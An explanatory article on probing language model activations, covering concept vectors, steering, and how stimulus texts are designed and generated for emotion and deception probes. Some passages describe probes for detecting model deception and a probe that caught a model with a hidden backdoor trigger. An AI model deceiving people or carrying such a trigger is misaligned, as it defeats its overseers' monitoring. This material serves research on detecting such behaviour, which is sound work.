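# Probing language models: how stimulus texts are made, and when findings carry over between models

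## How a concept is read from a model's activations

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Engineers don't choose what these numbers represent; that is a result of training. Probing is a family of methods for finding out what they represent. A researcher gives the model texts with known content, records the activations, and looks for a simple rule that recovers the content from the activations alone. If such a rule can distinguish stories about frightened people from stories about calm ones, the activations carry information about fear, or at least about something that accompanies fear in those stories.

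Researchers start with a question, such as whether a model has an internal state that stands for fear. They collect stimulus texts, some with the concept and some without, run the model on them, and record what it computes. They then reduce the recordings to one list of numbers, called the concept vector, before making a claim about the model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) followed these steps for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that the model itself wrote. A mistake in an early step is hard to spot later because researchers can't see from the finished vector which texts were used to make it.

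### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each, called the static token embedding. The token "bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or mortgages. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer consists of attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each token separately.

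Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this process in a way that probing research still relies on. Neither part of a layer overwrites what came before. Each reads a running total, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. They call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as

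h_ℓ = h_0 + the sum, over layers k = 1 to ℓ, of (Attn_k + MLP_k)

where h_0 is the embedding and h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. An activation, as the word will be used from here on, is the value of h_ℓ at one token. A 200-token story in a 32-layer model therefore leaves 6,400 activations, each a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

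Attention carries context forward, so the activation at "door" in a ghost story differs from the activation at "door" in a furniture catalogue. This difference makes probing possible. The individual entries in an activation have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the entries. The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that fits many concepts but has well-documented exceptions.

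### Two ways to find a direction

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the entries of an activation h, plus a constant:

score(h) = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

To train the probe, the researcher labels each recorded activation 1 for "afraid" or 0 for "calm", and an algorithm adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores predict the labels with as little error as possible. In logistic regression, a common version of this method, the predicted probability of "afraid" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the linear probe to Alain and Bengio (2016).

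The difference of means needs no training. Average the activations on the "afraid" texts to get m₁, average those on the "calm" texts to get m₀, and subtract:

v = m₁ − m₀

A new text with activation h has score(h) = v · (h − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score puts the text on the "afraid" side.

Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. If the average is (3, 1) on "afraid" texts and (1, 1) on "calm" texts, then v = (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). Subtracting the midpoint from a new text's activation of (2.5, 4) gives (0.5, 3), so the text's score is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1. The text counts as "afraid", with half the average "afraid" text's score of 2. Its second entry is far from the 1 in both averages, but this doesn't affect the score because the second entry of v is 0.

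Perhaps the second entry should affect the score. Suppose that within each group the two entries tend to rise together, with variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1. A calm text whose second entry is 3 would then typically have a first entry of 0.5, exactly like the new text. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method, accounts for this by multiplying v by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. Here that gives w = (4, −2), and the new text scores 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 3 = −4, the same as an average calm text. The new text is now classified as calm, whereas v alone put it in the other group.

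Real probes find directions somewhere between Fisher's discriminant and the difference of means. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) build a continuous family of directions from a Fisher-like discriminant to the difference of means. A model's activations have more entries than there are labelled texts, so the covariance matrix has no inverse until one adds a constant to its diagonal. The larger the constant, the closer the result is to the difference of means. A logistic-regression probe points in Fisher's direction if the two groups form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape and examples are plentiful, but examples are rarely plentiful.

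*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) includes another scoring rule, based on the cosine similarity between a new activation and the two class averages. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers drawn as arrows from zero. In the example, the new text has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the calm average and 0.77 with the afraid average, so choosing the class with the higher similarity would also classify the text as calm.

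### Which tokens, and which layer

A text produces one activation per token, but the formulas above require one per text. Pooling reduces the token activations to one. The simplest methods take the last token's activation or average over all tokens (mean pooling). Max pooling keeps only the highest values. Attention pooling learns from the labelled examples how much weight to give each token.

One reason to read the last token is that attention can draw on the whole text by then. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that the information reaching that token is compressed and filtered. Pooling across the text can recover signal that no single position keeps, though averaging dilutes a concept that shows in only a small part of the text, such as fear in one sentence out of ten. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged only from the 50th token onward, reasoning that the emotion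 should be apparent by then.

Comparisons have not shown any one method to be best. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than max pooling did in all three models they tried. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging over the last few tokens did about as well as the last token on one dataset and was often worse on another. A linear probe can also score every token, and averaging those scores gives the same result as mean pooling. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method, which has the advantage of showing where in a text the score is high.

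The choice of layer matters at least as much. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, made vectors for 20 emotions at four depths of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model with 24 layers, and measured how similar the vectors were. At layer 6 their average cosine similarity was 0.96, so "happy" and "hostile" had nearly the same vector. The average fell to 0.36 at layer 12, then rose to 0.41 at layer 18 and 0.93 at layer 24. Jeong attributes this to early activations mostly reflecting the token itself and late ones mostly reflecting the next token. Four layers of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, but a larger sweep points the same way. Sadeghi and Becker probed ten depths in three open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and a layer a little under halfway up came within 0.004 of the best layer's average score, on a scale where 0.5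 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Claude emotion study mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through. A layer somewhere in the middle is a decent first guess, and a sweep over layers takes so little compute that the guess should usually be checked.

### Steering

A vector can also go back into the model. Steering means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

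where α sets the strength. In the two-dimensional example, α = 1 takes the average calm activation (1, 1) to the average afraid one (3, 1). If the model's output then turns fearful, the direction has some causal influence on behaviour, which no amount of accurate scoring could establish.

The best direction for scoring is usually not the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions from their family at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could steer better just because it was applied more strongly. Directions nearer the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The toy example suggests why. The direction (4, −2) classifies well because it corrects for the second entry, but steering a text along it also lowers that entry, which does not differ on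 average between afraid and calm texts.

### Decoded, represented, used

Papers in this area make three different claims, often in the same words. The weakest is that information about the concept can be decoded, meaning that a probe predicts the label on texts it has not seen. This is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The probe used the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

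A probe's success in finding a property does not show that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models whose training task required a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task did not. Probes found the property about equally well in both.

A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept, meaning that the activation stands for fear wherever it occurs, and not for something that happened to accompany fear in the stimulus texts. Philosophers require more than correlation for this. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes of circumstance; and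 the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink the printer had in stock, but people use only the information about the streets to find their way. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition but does not establish the other three.

The third claim, that the model uses the representation when it produces a particular behaviour, is narrower and harder to establish. A model might represent fear to continue a novel but not use that representation when deciding whether to refuse a request. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied human gamblers' tendency to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a difference-of-means direction for "settled" against "on paper" in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.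 The direction separated new prompts well, including a set written by a different model, but steering along it barely changed the model's bets. On a scale of 1 to 1,000 francs, the average bet moved by 7 to 15 francs, the median did not move, and steering in the opposite direction also raised the average.

That null result concerns only one direction at one layer, and the same information could be elsewhere in the model. Steering also barely shifted the model's answers when Walsh and Barkett asked it outright whether a loss was settled, so steering along this direction may have little effect on the model's behavior in general.

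Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that much of what a truth probe picked up in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had only a small effect on the model's answers. They broke the model's activations down into thousands of component directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large set. Of the 100 components most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing components on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that were only on the probe's list flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

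Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector can disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally take.

### Why researchers have texts written to order

This method requires two sets of texts that differ in the concept, and existing text seldom supplies them. Sentiment is an exception, and Sadeghi and Becker used 2,000 Yelp reviews that were already sorted into positive and negative. Nobody has sorted the web into paragraphs where a character is desperate and paragraphs where one is merely nervous. Such paragraphs are rare, and someone would have to read and label them. They also tend to differ in more than the emotion, since fear appears in horror fiction and accident reports, and calm in travel writing. A difference of means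 captures every average difference between the two sets, including confounds, which are properties such as genre and vocabulary that vary along with the label.

Researchers use texts written for the study to try to hold the topic fixed and vary only the concept. Each of Walsh and Barkett's pairs presents the same kind of scenario in two versions, one with the outcome still open and one with it closed. Today a language model usually writes the texts, and its writing has patterns of its own. The first question about any concept vector is therefore how much of it comes from the way the texts were written.

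The second question is whether the result holds in another model. The vector cannot simply be copied, because the other model's activation vectors may have a different number of entries. The axes of the residual stream are also arbitrary, so the list (2, 0) that means "more afraid than calm" in one model has no particular meaning in another. Less literal findings might carry over, such as which concepts lie close together, or a direction after some translation between the two spaces. Only measurements on the second model can show whether they do.

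## Designing and generating the stimulus texts

Before asking a language model to write any stories, a researcher has to decide how the groups of texts will differ and what they will share. The researcher also has to decide whether the texts may name the concept, how many to make, which neutral texts to include alongside them, and how to screen the output. Together, these choices determine which confounds end up in the concept vector. The choice of generator, the model that writes the texts, also matters, but researchers face the decisions below whichever model they use.

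### Three kinds of contrast

The simplest design contrasts true statements with false ones. For example, "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" goes in one group, and the same sentence with "smallest" goes in the other. Such statements are easy to collect and label, and researchers have used them to build lie detectors. But a model can read a false sentence without anyone lying. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also cite a 2024 finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes of this kind misclassified negated versions of their own training statements. These errors indicate that the probes had not learned to distinguish true statements from false ones.

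Paired instructions vary whether the speaker is meant to be honest, rather than whether the statement is true. In a format that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model receives the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researcher then feeds in a statement as if the model had written it, and records the activations on all but its last five tokens. The recording therefore stops at about "The blue whale is the", before the words that make the statement true or false. The same words follow both instructions, so any difference between the two groups of activations must come from the instruction.

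An emotion is harder to isolate in a single sentence, so Sofroniew and colleagues used short stories. In each story, a character feels a given emotion in a given situation, such as receiving an eviction notice. A calm story and a desperate story about an eviction share a premise but few words. The stories are closer to ordinary text than the other two formats, but they also vary more, so the researcher has to average over many of them to control the variation.

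The wording of the contrasting instructions can strongly affect how well a probe performs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B IT, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and tokens. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the facts and 0.6 per cent for the tokens.

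They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs and partial truths. On ten test sets of Gemma's own answers, the standard honest-or-deceptive pair had an average AUC of 0.689. Using the best specialised pair for each set raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain came on questions where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. The standard pair scored 0.374 there, worse than chance, so it tended to rate truthful answers as more deceptive than lies. A pair about giving the convenient answer scored 0.697.

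Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each test set by looking at the results on that set, so someone who has to choose a pair in advance should expect less than 0.797. The variance shares also depend on how much each factor varied, and the three layers tested were probably more alike than the dozens of instruction pairs.

Natarajan and colleagues take the small effect of the facts as a sign that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than specific content. But every fact appeared under both instructions, so the facts would have made little difference whatever the probes detected. The halves of the specialised pairs also differ in more than honesty. For example, the honest half of the "evasion" pair asks for a direct and concise answer, so the probe might partly detect concision. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that features of the prompts unrelated to deception could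 explain some of the gains.

### Crossing every label with every topic

Stories about different emotions have to differ in wording, but their topics can be balanced. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 100 topics and had Claude write 12 stories for every combination of topic and emotion (a crossed design). With 171 emotions, that makes 205,200 stories, or 1,200 per emotion.

To see why it works, suppose that the activation for a story with emotion e and topic t is a sum:

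h = μ + a_e + b_t + c_et + noise

Here μ is common to all stories, a_e is the average effect of the emotion, b_t is the average effect of the topic, and c_et is the effect specific to that emotion in that topic. When we average over all the stories for one emotion, the noise shrinks as the number of stories grows, and the c_et terms average to zero because a_e already includes their average. This leaves μ + a_e + b̄, where b̄ is the average topic effect. Every emotion has the same topics in the same proportions, so b̄ is the same for all of them, and subtracting the calm average from the afraid average leaves a_afraid − a_calm.

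If topics are not balanced across emotions, the difference of means partly reflects topic. Suppose one entry of the activation is 4 in stories about evictions and 0 in stories about lost friends, whatever the emotion. If 9 of 12 afraid stories are about evictions but only 3 of 12 calm ones are, this entry averages 3 in the afraid group and 1 in the calm group. The difference of 2 is entirely because of topic. With six eviction stories in each group, both averages are 2 and the difference is 0.

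Crossing has two limits. The first is that a_e is an average over the chosen topics. The published topics are mostly everyday upsets and surprises among relatives, neighbours and colleagues, and none is set in wartime. If fear in a trench affects the model differently from fear of losing a job, the "afraid" vector reflects only the latter.

The other limit is that the generator adds details that the topic doesn't specify. One topic is "Someone finds their grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop". In a published "desperate" story that matches this topic, the character's rent cheque has bounced, his phone is cut off and he has come to pawn his games console. If desperate characters tend to be short of money whatever the topic, money trouble varies with the emotion, and crossing topics with emotions cannot remove it. "Bankrupt" is among the five tokens that the finished "desperate" vector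 promotes most. The association with money could be a confound or a fair part of what desperation means, and the averages can't be used to distinguish the two.

Matched pairs offer tighter control where the concept allows them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) pairs a good and a bad reply to the same user message in most of its test sets, so a probe that relies on the topic of the message scores at chance.

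Sofroniew and colleagues also crossed two labels in another set of dialogues, specifying one emotion for the human speaker and another for the AI. This lets researchers average over one speaker's emotion while studying the other's.

### Banning the concept's name

If the stories about fear contain the word "afraid", a probe can succeed by detecting that word from its static token embedding alone. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore told Claude never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, imposed the same ban on stories about 23 emotions.

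Claude seems to follow the instruction. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, regenerated the whole corpus from the published prompt, read 300 of the stories, and found none that used its own emotion word or an obvious variant. Hollowell did not check for synonyms.

The ban has the side effect of making the generator rely on stock gestures. In four of the five published stories for "surprised", a character's jaw goes slack or mouth falls open. In two of the five for "nervous", someone wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. Five stories out of 1,200 are a small sample, but they suggest that the ban replaces one verbal cue with several weaker ones.

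Paired instructions have a related problem. The researcher records activations only on the statement after the instruction, but attention can carry information about the word "deceptive" from the instruction into those activations. Varying the wording across several pairs would at least make the probe less dependent on any one word.

### How many texts

Studies of emotion vectors have used very different numbers of stories per emotion. The Claude study used 1,200, *Reading Between The Lines* used 125, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used 9 from each of two generators. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, compared two sizes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using 12 short scenarios that each imply an emotion without naming it. With 50 stories for each of 30 emotions, the right vector scored highest on 6 of the 12 scenarios. With the full design of 1,200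 stories for each of 171 emotions, it scored highest on 9. This suggests that more stories help, but 12 scenarios are few, and Hong tried nothing between 50 and 1,200 stories per emotion.

Checkervarty measured more systematically how much data is needed, using trained probes for three concepts that a company might want to monitor: whether a situation is high-stakes (such as issuing a tornado warning rather than looking up last year's energy use), whether the assistant's reply could harm someone, and whether the reply followed the user's instruction. Four generators wrote labelled conversations, and Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them, redrawing the sample eight times for most sample sizes. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT and, as a check, from three smaller models. Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 sets, each containing a different kind of conversation.

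When the prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the high-stakes probes on the larger Gemma model stopped improving at 110 to 170 samples, and the harmful-reply probes at 110 to 350. Checkervarty counted a probe as still improving if doubling the data raised its AUC by more than 0.01. None of the four instruction probes stopped improving before 350 samples, and two were still improving at 590. Cutting the data from 590 samples to 80 lowered AUC by at most 0.055 for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes, but by 0.21 for one of the instruction probes.

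Instruction-following might simply be harder to learn. To find out, Checkervarty fitted a curve to each set of scores and read off the half-gain size, which is the number of samples at which a probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The comparison was between probes trained only on the kind of conversation in the test set and probes trained on a mixture of all the kinds. These are the median results for generated texts:

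| Concept | Half-gain size, same kind only | Half-gain size, mixture of kinds | AUC when trained on one kind and tested on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 0.86 |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 0.80 |

The three concepts need almost equally little data within a single kind of conversation, but they differ in how much training on one kind helps with another. A probe trained to recognise high stakes in medical notes mostly recognises them in chat as well, whereas training a probe to spot unjustified refusals helps less with spotting replies that contradict a supplied document. Checkervarty attributes 79 per cent of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two concepts to this difference. Repeating the test with real conversations gave 66 per cent.

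Earlier studies advised spending a budget on many kinds of text before making many texts of each kind. Checkervarty's results support the first half of this advice for every concept, but how many texts of each kind to add depends on how well the kinds substitute for one another. The paper offers a rule for estimating this in advance. List the K kinds of text that the concept covers, generate some of each, train a probe on one kind, and measure its average AUC on the others, T. The mixture then needs about R times as many samples as a single kind would, where

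R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If the kinds substitute perfectly, T = 1 and R = 1. If they do not help one another at all, T = 0.5 and R = K. For the generated instruction texts, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so the rule predicts R = 3, about half the measured median of 6.3. The rule was more accurate on real conversations, where it predicted 5.1 and the measured value was 4.7, but someone without real conversations can rely only on the generated ones. For the concept that needed the most data, the rule would have led them to generate too little.

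Generating more texts doesn't make up for a vague prompt. When the generators received only a definition of instruction-following and an example, the resulting probes averaged an AUC of 0.71 at 590 samples. With texts from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the AUC fell from 0.78 at 80 samples to 0.71 at 590. A paragraph describing the kinds of conversation to write raised the final AUC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators.

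The evidence covers only three concepts, and for about a third of the curves the uncertainty in the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The counts also apply to trained probes, so a difference of means may need more or fewer texts. The method would still apply to an emotion corpus. A researcher could make the "afraid" vector from stories on some topics and test it on stories about the rest. If it worked equally well on both sets, adding more topics would help little.

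### From stories to vectors

Starting the average at the 50th token discards roughly the first third of a 100- to 150-word story, the length Hong used. Models split text into tokens differently, so the 50th token can fall at a different word in each model.

With one activation per story, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion to get m_e, and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions:

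v_e = m_e − m̄

Each vector therefore contrasts one emotion with the rest of the list, not with neutral text. The "calm" vector, for example, describes how calm stories differ from the average emotional story. Anything all the stories share cancels, including that they are fiction, the parts of Claude's style that do not vary with the emotion, and whatever distinguishes emotional text from unemotional text. The vectors also depend on which emotions are on the list. Adding twenty more words for anger would move m̄ towards anger and shift every vector by the same amount. The difference between any two vectors would not change, but the angle between them, and hence their cosine similarity, could.

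The last step uses neutral texts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that text without emotional content could still move the activations along the raw vectors. They recorded activations on a set of unemotional dialogues and computed the principal components. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The team kept enough components to explain half of the variance. If the first three explained 30, 15 and 8 per cent, for instance, they would keep all three. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector:

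v′ = v − (v · u₁)u₁ − (v · u₂)u₂ − …

where each u is a component of length 1. If v = (2, 3) and the neutral texts vary mainly along u = (0, 1), then v · u = 3 and v′ = (2, 0). The reasoning is that a direction with a lot of variation in unemotional text probably doesn't stand for an emotion. If such a direction also carries some emotional content, however, the step removes that too.

The procedure can remove only the kinds of variation that the neutral texts contain. In the neutral dialogues, a person asks an AI assistant for help with things like code, facts or practical tasks. These dialogues may reveal directions that separate programming from history, but they reveal little about variation within fiction, such as the difference between first-person and third-person narration. The generator also had to write them from the same 100 topics as the stories while avoiding all emotion and pleasantries,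 so an eviction notice had to become a dry request for information. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* instead used 40 neutral stories, which match the form of the emotional texts more closely.

In practice, this step seems to matter less than the others. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it reduced token-to-token fluctuations and that their qualitative findings held without it. In Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B, it removed 18 per cent of the variance in the raw emotion vectors and raised the correlation between one of their main axes and human ratings of how activated each emotion is from 0.62 to 0.67.

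### Screening what the generator wrote

Generated texts sometimes fail to convey the intended concept, so someone has to check the labels. Sofroniew and colleagues read 300 stories, ten for each of 30 emotions, but did not publish a pass rate or say how many people did the reading. Hollowell read a sample of the same size from the regenerated corpus and judged that 298 of the 300 stories clearly showed the intended emotion. Of the two failures, one only implied exasperation and the other portrayed guilt instead of perplexity. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reader, and the sample contained no stories for 141 of the 171 emotions. A generator could easily handle "angry" well and "valiant" badly. Reading two or three stories for every emotion would take about as long and would catch an emotion that the generator consistently gets wrong.

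Language models can do part of the checking for large sets. Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies and for instruction-following include a conversation only if two model judges confirmed its intended label, and the study reports a manual check of 30 to 40 per cent of the included conversations.

The evidence for filtering texts by quality is weaker than the evidence for removing wrong labels. In one experiment, Checkervarty dropped the texts that were easiest for a simple word-counting classifier to label, to try to make the probe learn something deeper. This changed the average AUC by −0.0001 across 43 sets of texts written to fool earlier probes. Rebalancing the mix of conversation formats changed the average AUC by 0.002, which was within the margin of error.

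### What to record

Sofroniew and colleagues published much of what other researchers need to rebuild their texts: the emotion words, the topics, the prompts and some sample stories. They did not publish the code, the full corpus or the neutral dialogues. Hong could not find the number of neutral dialogues and used 200 question-and-answer exchanges, while Hollowell generated 500 dialogues from the original prompt. This difference in neutral texts led the two replications to remove different directions from their vectors, regardless of which models they studied.

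A good record gives the exact version of the model that generated the texts. Hollowell, for example, gives the dated version, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, rather than just the product name, "Claude Sonnet 4.5". A good record also includes the full prompts and the values that filled their blanks, the sampling settings, and the number of texts for each combination of label and topic.

Papers should also report which outputs were rejected or edited. Hollowell reports removing stray material from about 185 stories (0.09 per cent), which is too few to matter. But when Checkervarty had generators write conversations to fool a probe, formatting errors made about two-thirds of those from Llama-3.3-70B unusable. The remaining third may not be typical of what the model writes, and readers can only take this into account if they know about the losses.

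For replication, the texts themselves are more useful than the instructions for generating them. Generation involves chance, so the same prompts and model version produce a different corpus each time, and a company can withdraw a model. Hollowell points out that any numerical gap between the replication and the original could come from the different model, the different stories or the details that had to be guessed. Comparing one corpus from each study cannot separate these causes.

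Hollowell's own release has a similar gap. The page for *Gemma Emotion Vectors* provides the finished vectors as a file but only instructions for generating the 205,200 stories, so others can reproduce the later analyses exactly but not the extraction of the vectors. Checkervarty released the generated texts along with the recorded activations for the test sets, so others can score a new probe on those sets without running the language model.

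## Choosing which model writes the texts

The prompts described above work with any writer, so the researcher has to choose who writes the texts. The subject model can write its own, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the emotion study. Alternatively, a different model or people can write them all, or several models can each write a share.

To see what depends on this choice, take the sum used earlier for topics and put the generator in the topic's place. Suppose the activation for a story about emotion e by generator k is

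h = μ + a_e + g_k + d_ek + noise

Here a_e is the effect of the emotion regardless of which generator writes the story, g_k is the generator's overall style (such as short sentences), and d_ek is specific to how that generator writes that emotion (such as giving nervous characters sweaty palms). If one generator writes everything, g_k is the same for every emotion and subtraction removes it. Subtraction doesn't remove d_ek, and adding more stories from the same generator doesn't help, because the same habit recurs in all of them.

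### The subject model as writer

People usually want to use the finished vector on text the model writes itself, and self-written stimulus texts resemble that text. For example, a company that monitors a model for signs of desperation will record activations while the model writes its replies. A vector made from another writer's prose may work less well on those replies.

In the transformers described earlier, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Given the same preceding tokens, the model therefore computes the same activations, apart from rounding, whether it has just written the text or a researcher has pasted it in. A model's own text does differ from other text in that it consists mostly of tokens to which the model gave a fairly high probability. The context can also differ, because the model's instructions are still there while it is writing.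 Researchers can vary this by feeding the stories back with or without the prompt.

One experiment measured the benefit of self-written text, although for a different tool. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in words. Part of its training is to predict the tokens before or after a stretch of text from that text's activations. The text originally came from the web. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced it with reasoning written by the model under study. They argue that predicting the next words of a web page mostly requires knowing the preceding text, whereas the next words of the model's own reasoning depend on what the model is computing, so its activations should contain more of the information needed to predict them.

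The replacement raised the oracle's chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Bauer and colleagues call the effect modest. Improving another part of the training data, the questions and answers, raised the score more than twice as much, from 0.244 to 0.310.

Even the gain of 0.03 might not come from the subject model having written the texts. The swap also replaced general web pages with step-by-step reasoning, much of it mathematical, and several of the benchmark's tasks concern a model's reasoning. Reasoning by a different model on the same problems would have been a useful control. Bauer and colleagues add that their comparison is imperfect because their new question-and-answer data also draws on the model's own reasoning. The result is a mild reason to prefer texts that resemble the eventual use, but it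 provides little evidence about whether the subject model has to write them.

### When every model writes its own

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models represent fear in the same way, and has each write its own stories about fear. If the resulting vectors differ, the models may represent fear differently, or one may have written about monsters and the other about redundancy notices. In the notation above, both the reader and d_ek have changed. Hollowell gives this confound as the reason for not letting each subject model write its own stories.

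Jeong argues that base models cannot reliably respond to a request such as "write a sad story", because they have not been trained to follow instructions. If a vector made from a base model's own texts fails, the cause could be that the model didn't write what was requested, rather than that it lacks the representation.

The prompt also doesn't guarantee usable text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study of what researchers can decode from simple word vectors, generated 1,300 texts with the Claude study's prompt and had to discard 493, almost all because they named an emotion. That left between 41 and 91 stories for each emotion. Emotions that are hard to convey without naming them lose the most stories, and the stories that remain may be unusual. If every subject model writes its own corpus, the losses will also differ between models.

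### Writing compared with reading

Jeong compared vectors from texts that small models wrote themselves with vectors from ready-made passages, and the vectors from self-written texts appeared to be better. In the writing condition, each model wrote ten stories for each of 20 emotions, and Jeong recorded the activation at the midpoint of each story. In the reading condition, the same model read three short passages per emotion, and Jeong recorded the activation at the last token. In both conditions, Jeong used a middle layer and subtracted a neutral average to get the vector.

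Success was measured by the average cosine similarity between the vectors for different emotions, where a lower value means better separation. Writing gave the lower value in all seven cases that allowed a comparison. The similarity ranged from 0.36 to 0.63 for writing and from 0.60 to 0.67 for reading. The average gap between the two was 0.18 in the four instruction-tuned models and 0.10 in the three base models.

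The comparison does not isolate authorship. The two conditions also differ in the number of texts, the token position and the context:

- The number of texts may matter least. When Jeong left out one passage at a time in SmolLM2-1.7B, the average for reading moved only from 0.67 to 0.65. The difference in numbers may also be smaller than it looks. Jeong used five prompt templates per emotion and reports deterministic generation throughout, so the same prompt would always give the same story and the ten stories would include at most five different ones.
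- Token position could matter a good deal. The last token of a passage is usually a full stop, where much of the activation may concern what tends to follow a finished passage. All the passages would share that part, which would push their vectors together.
- In the writing condition the model's instructions came before the story. If they named the emotion, as "write a sad story" does, attention could carry the word forward to the midpoint.

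Well-separated vectors can also be inaccurate. If a model set its happy stories at weddings and its hostile ones in car parks, the two vectors would be far apart for reasons that have little to do with emotion. A model reading a few carefully matched passages might produce vectors that are closer together but represent the emotions more accurately.

A second study by the same researcher weakens the case further. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) measured whether two sets of vectors agreed on which pairs of emotions are close together and which are far apart. It used a rank correlation, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none. Vectors from reading and vectors from writing agreed at 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B. These low scores are weak evidence that it matters who wrote the text, because different versions of the writing method agreed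 even less with each other. Changing eight details, such as the number of prompts, the maximum length of the stories and the layer, produced vectors that agreed with the original ones at only 0.02 to 0.03 in both models.

Jeong also ran the writing method twice with those details fixed, changing only the precision of the model's stored numbers (8 or 16 bits). Agreement between the runs was 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Self-written text probably makes this problem worse, because a rounding difference can change one word of a story, and every later word depends on that change. The same model at two precisions may therefore write two different corpora. For the study's main comparison of twelve models, Jeong avoided this problem by having every model read the same passages.

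### One outside generator

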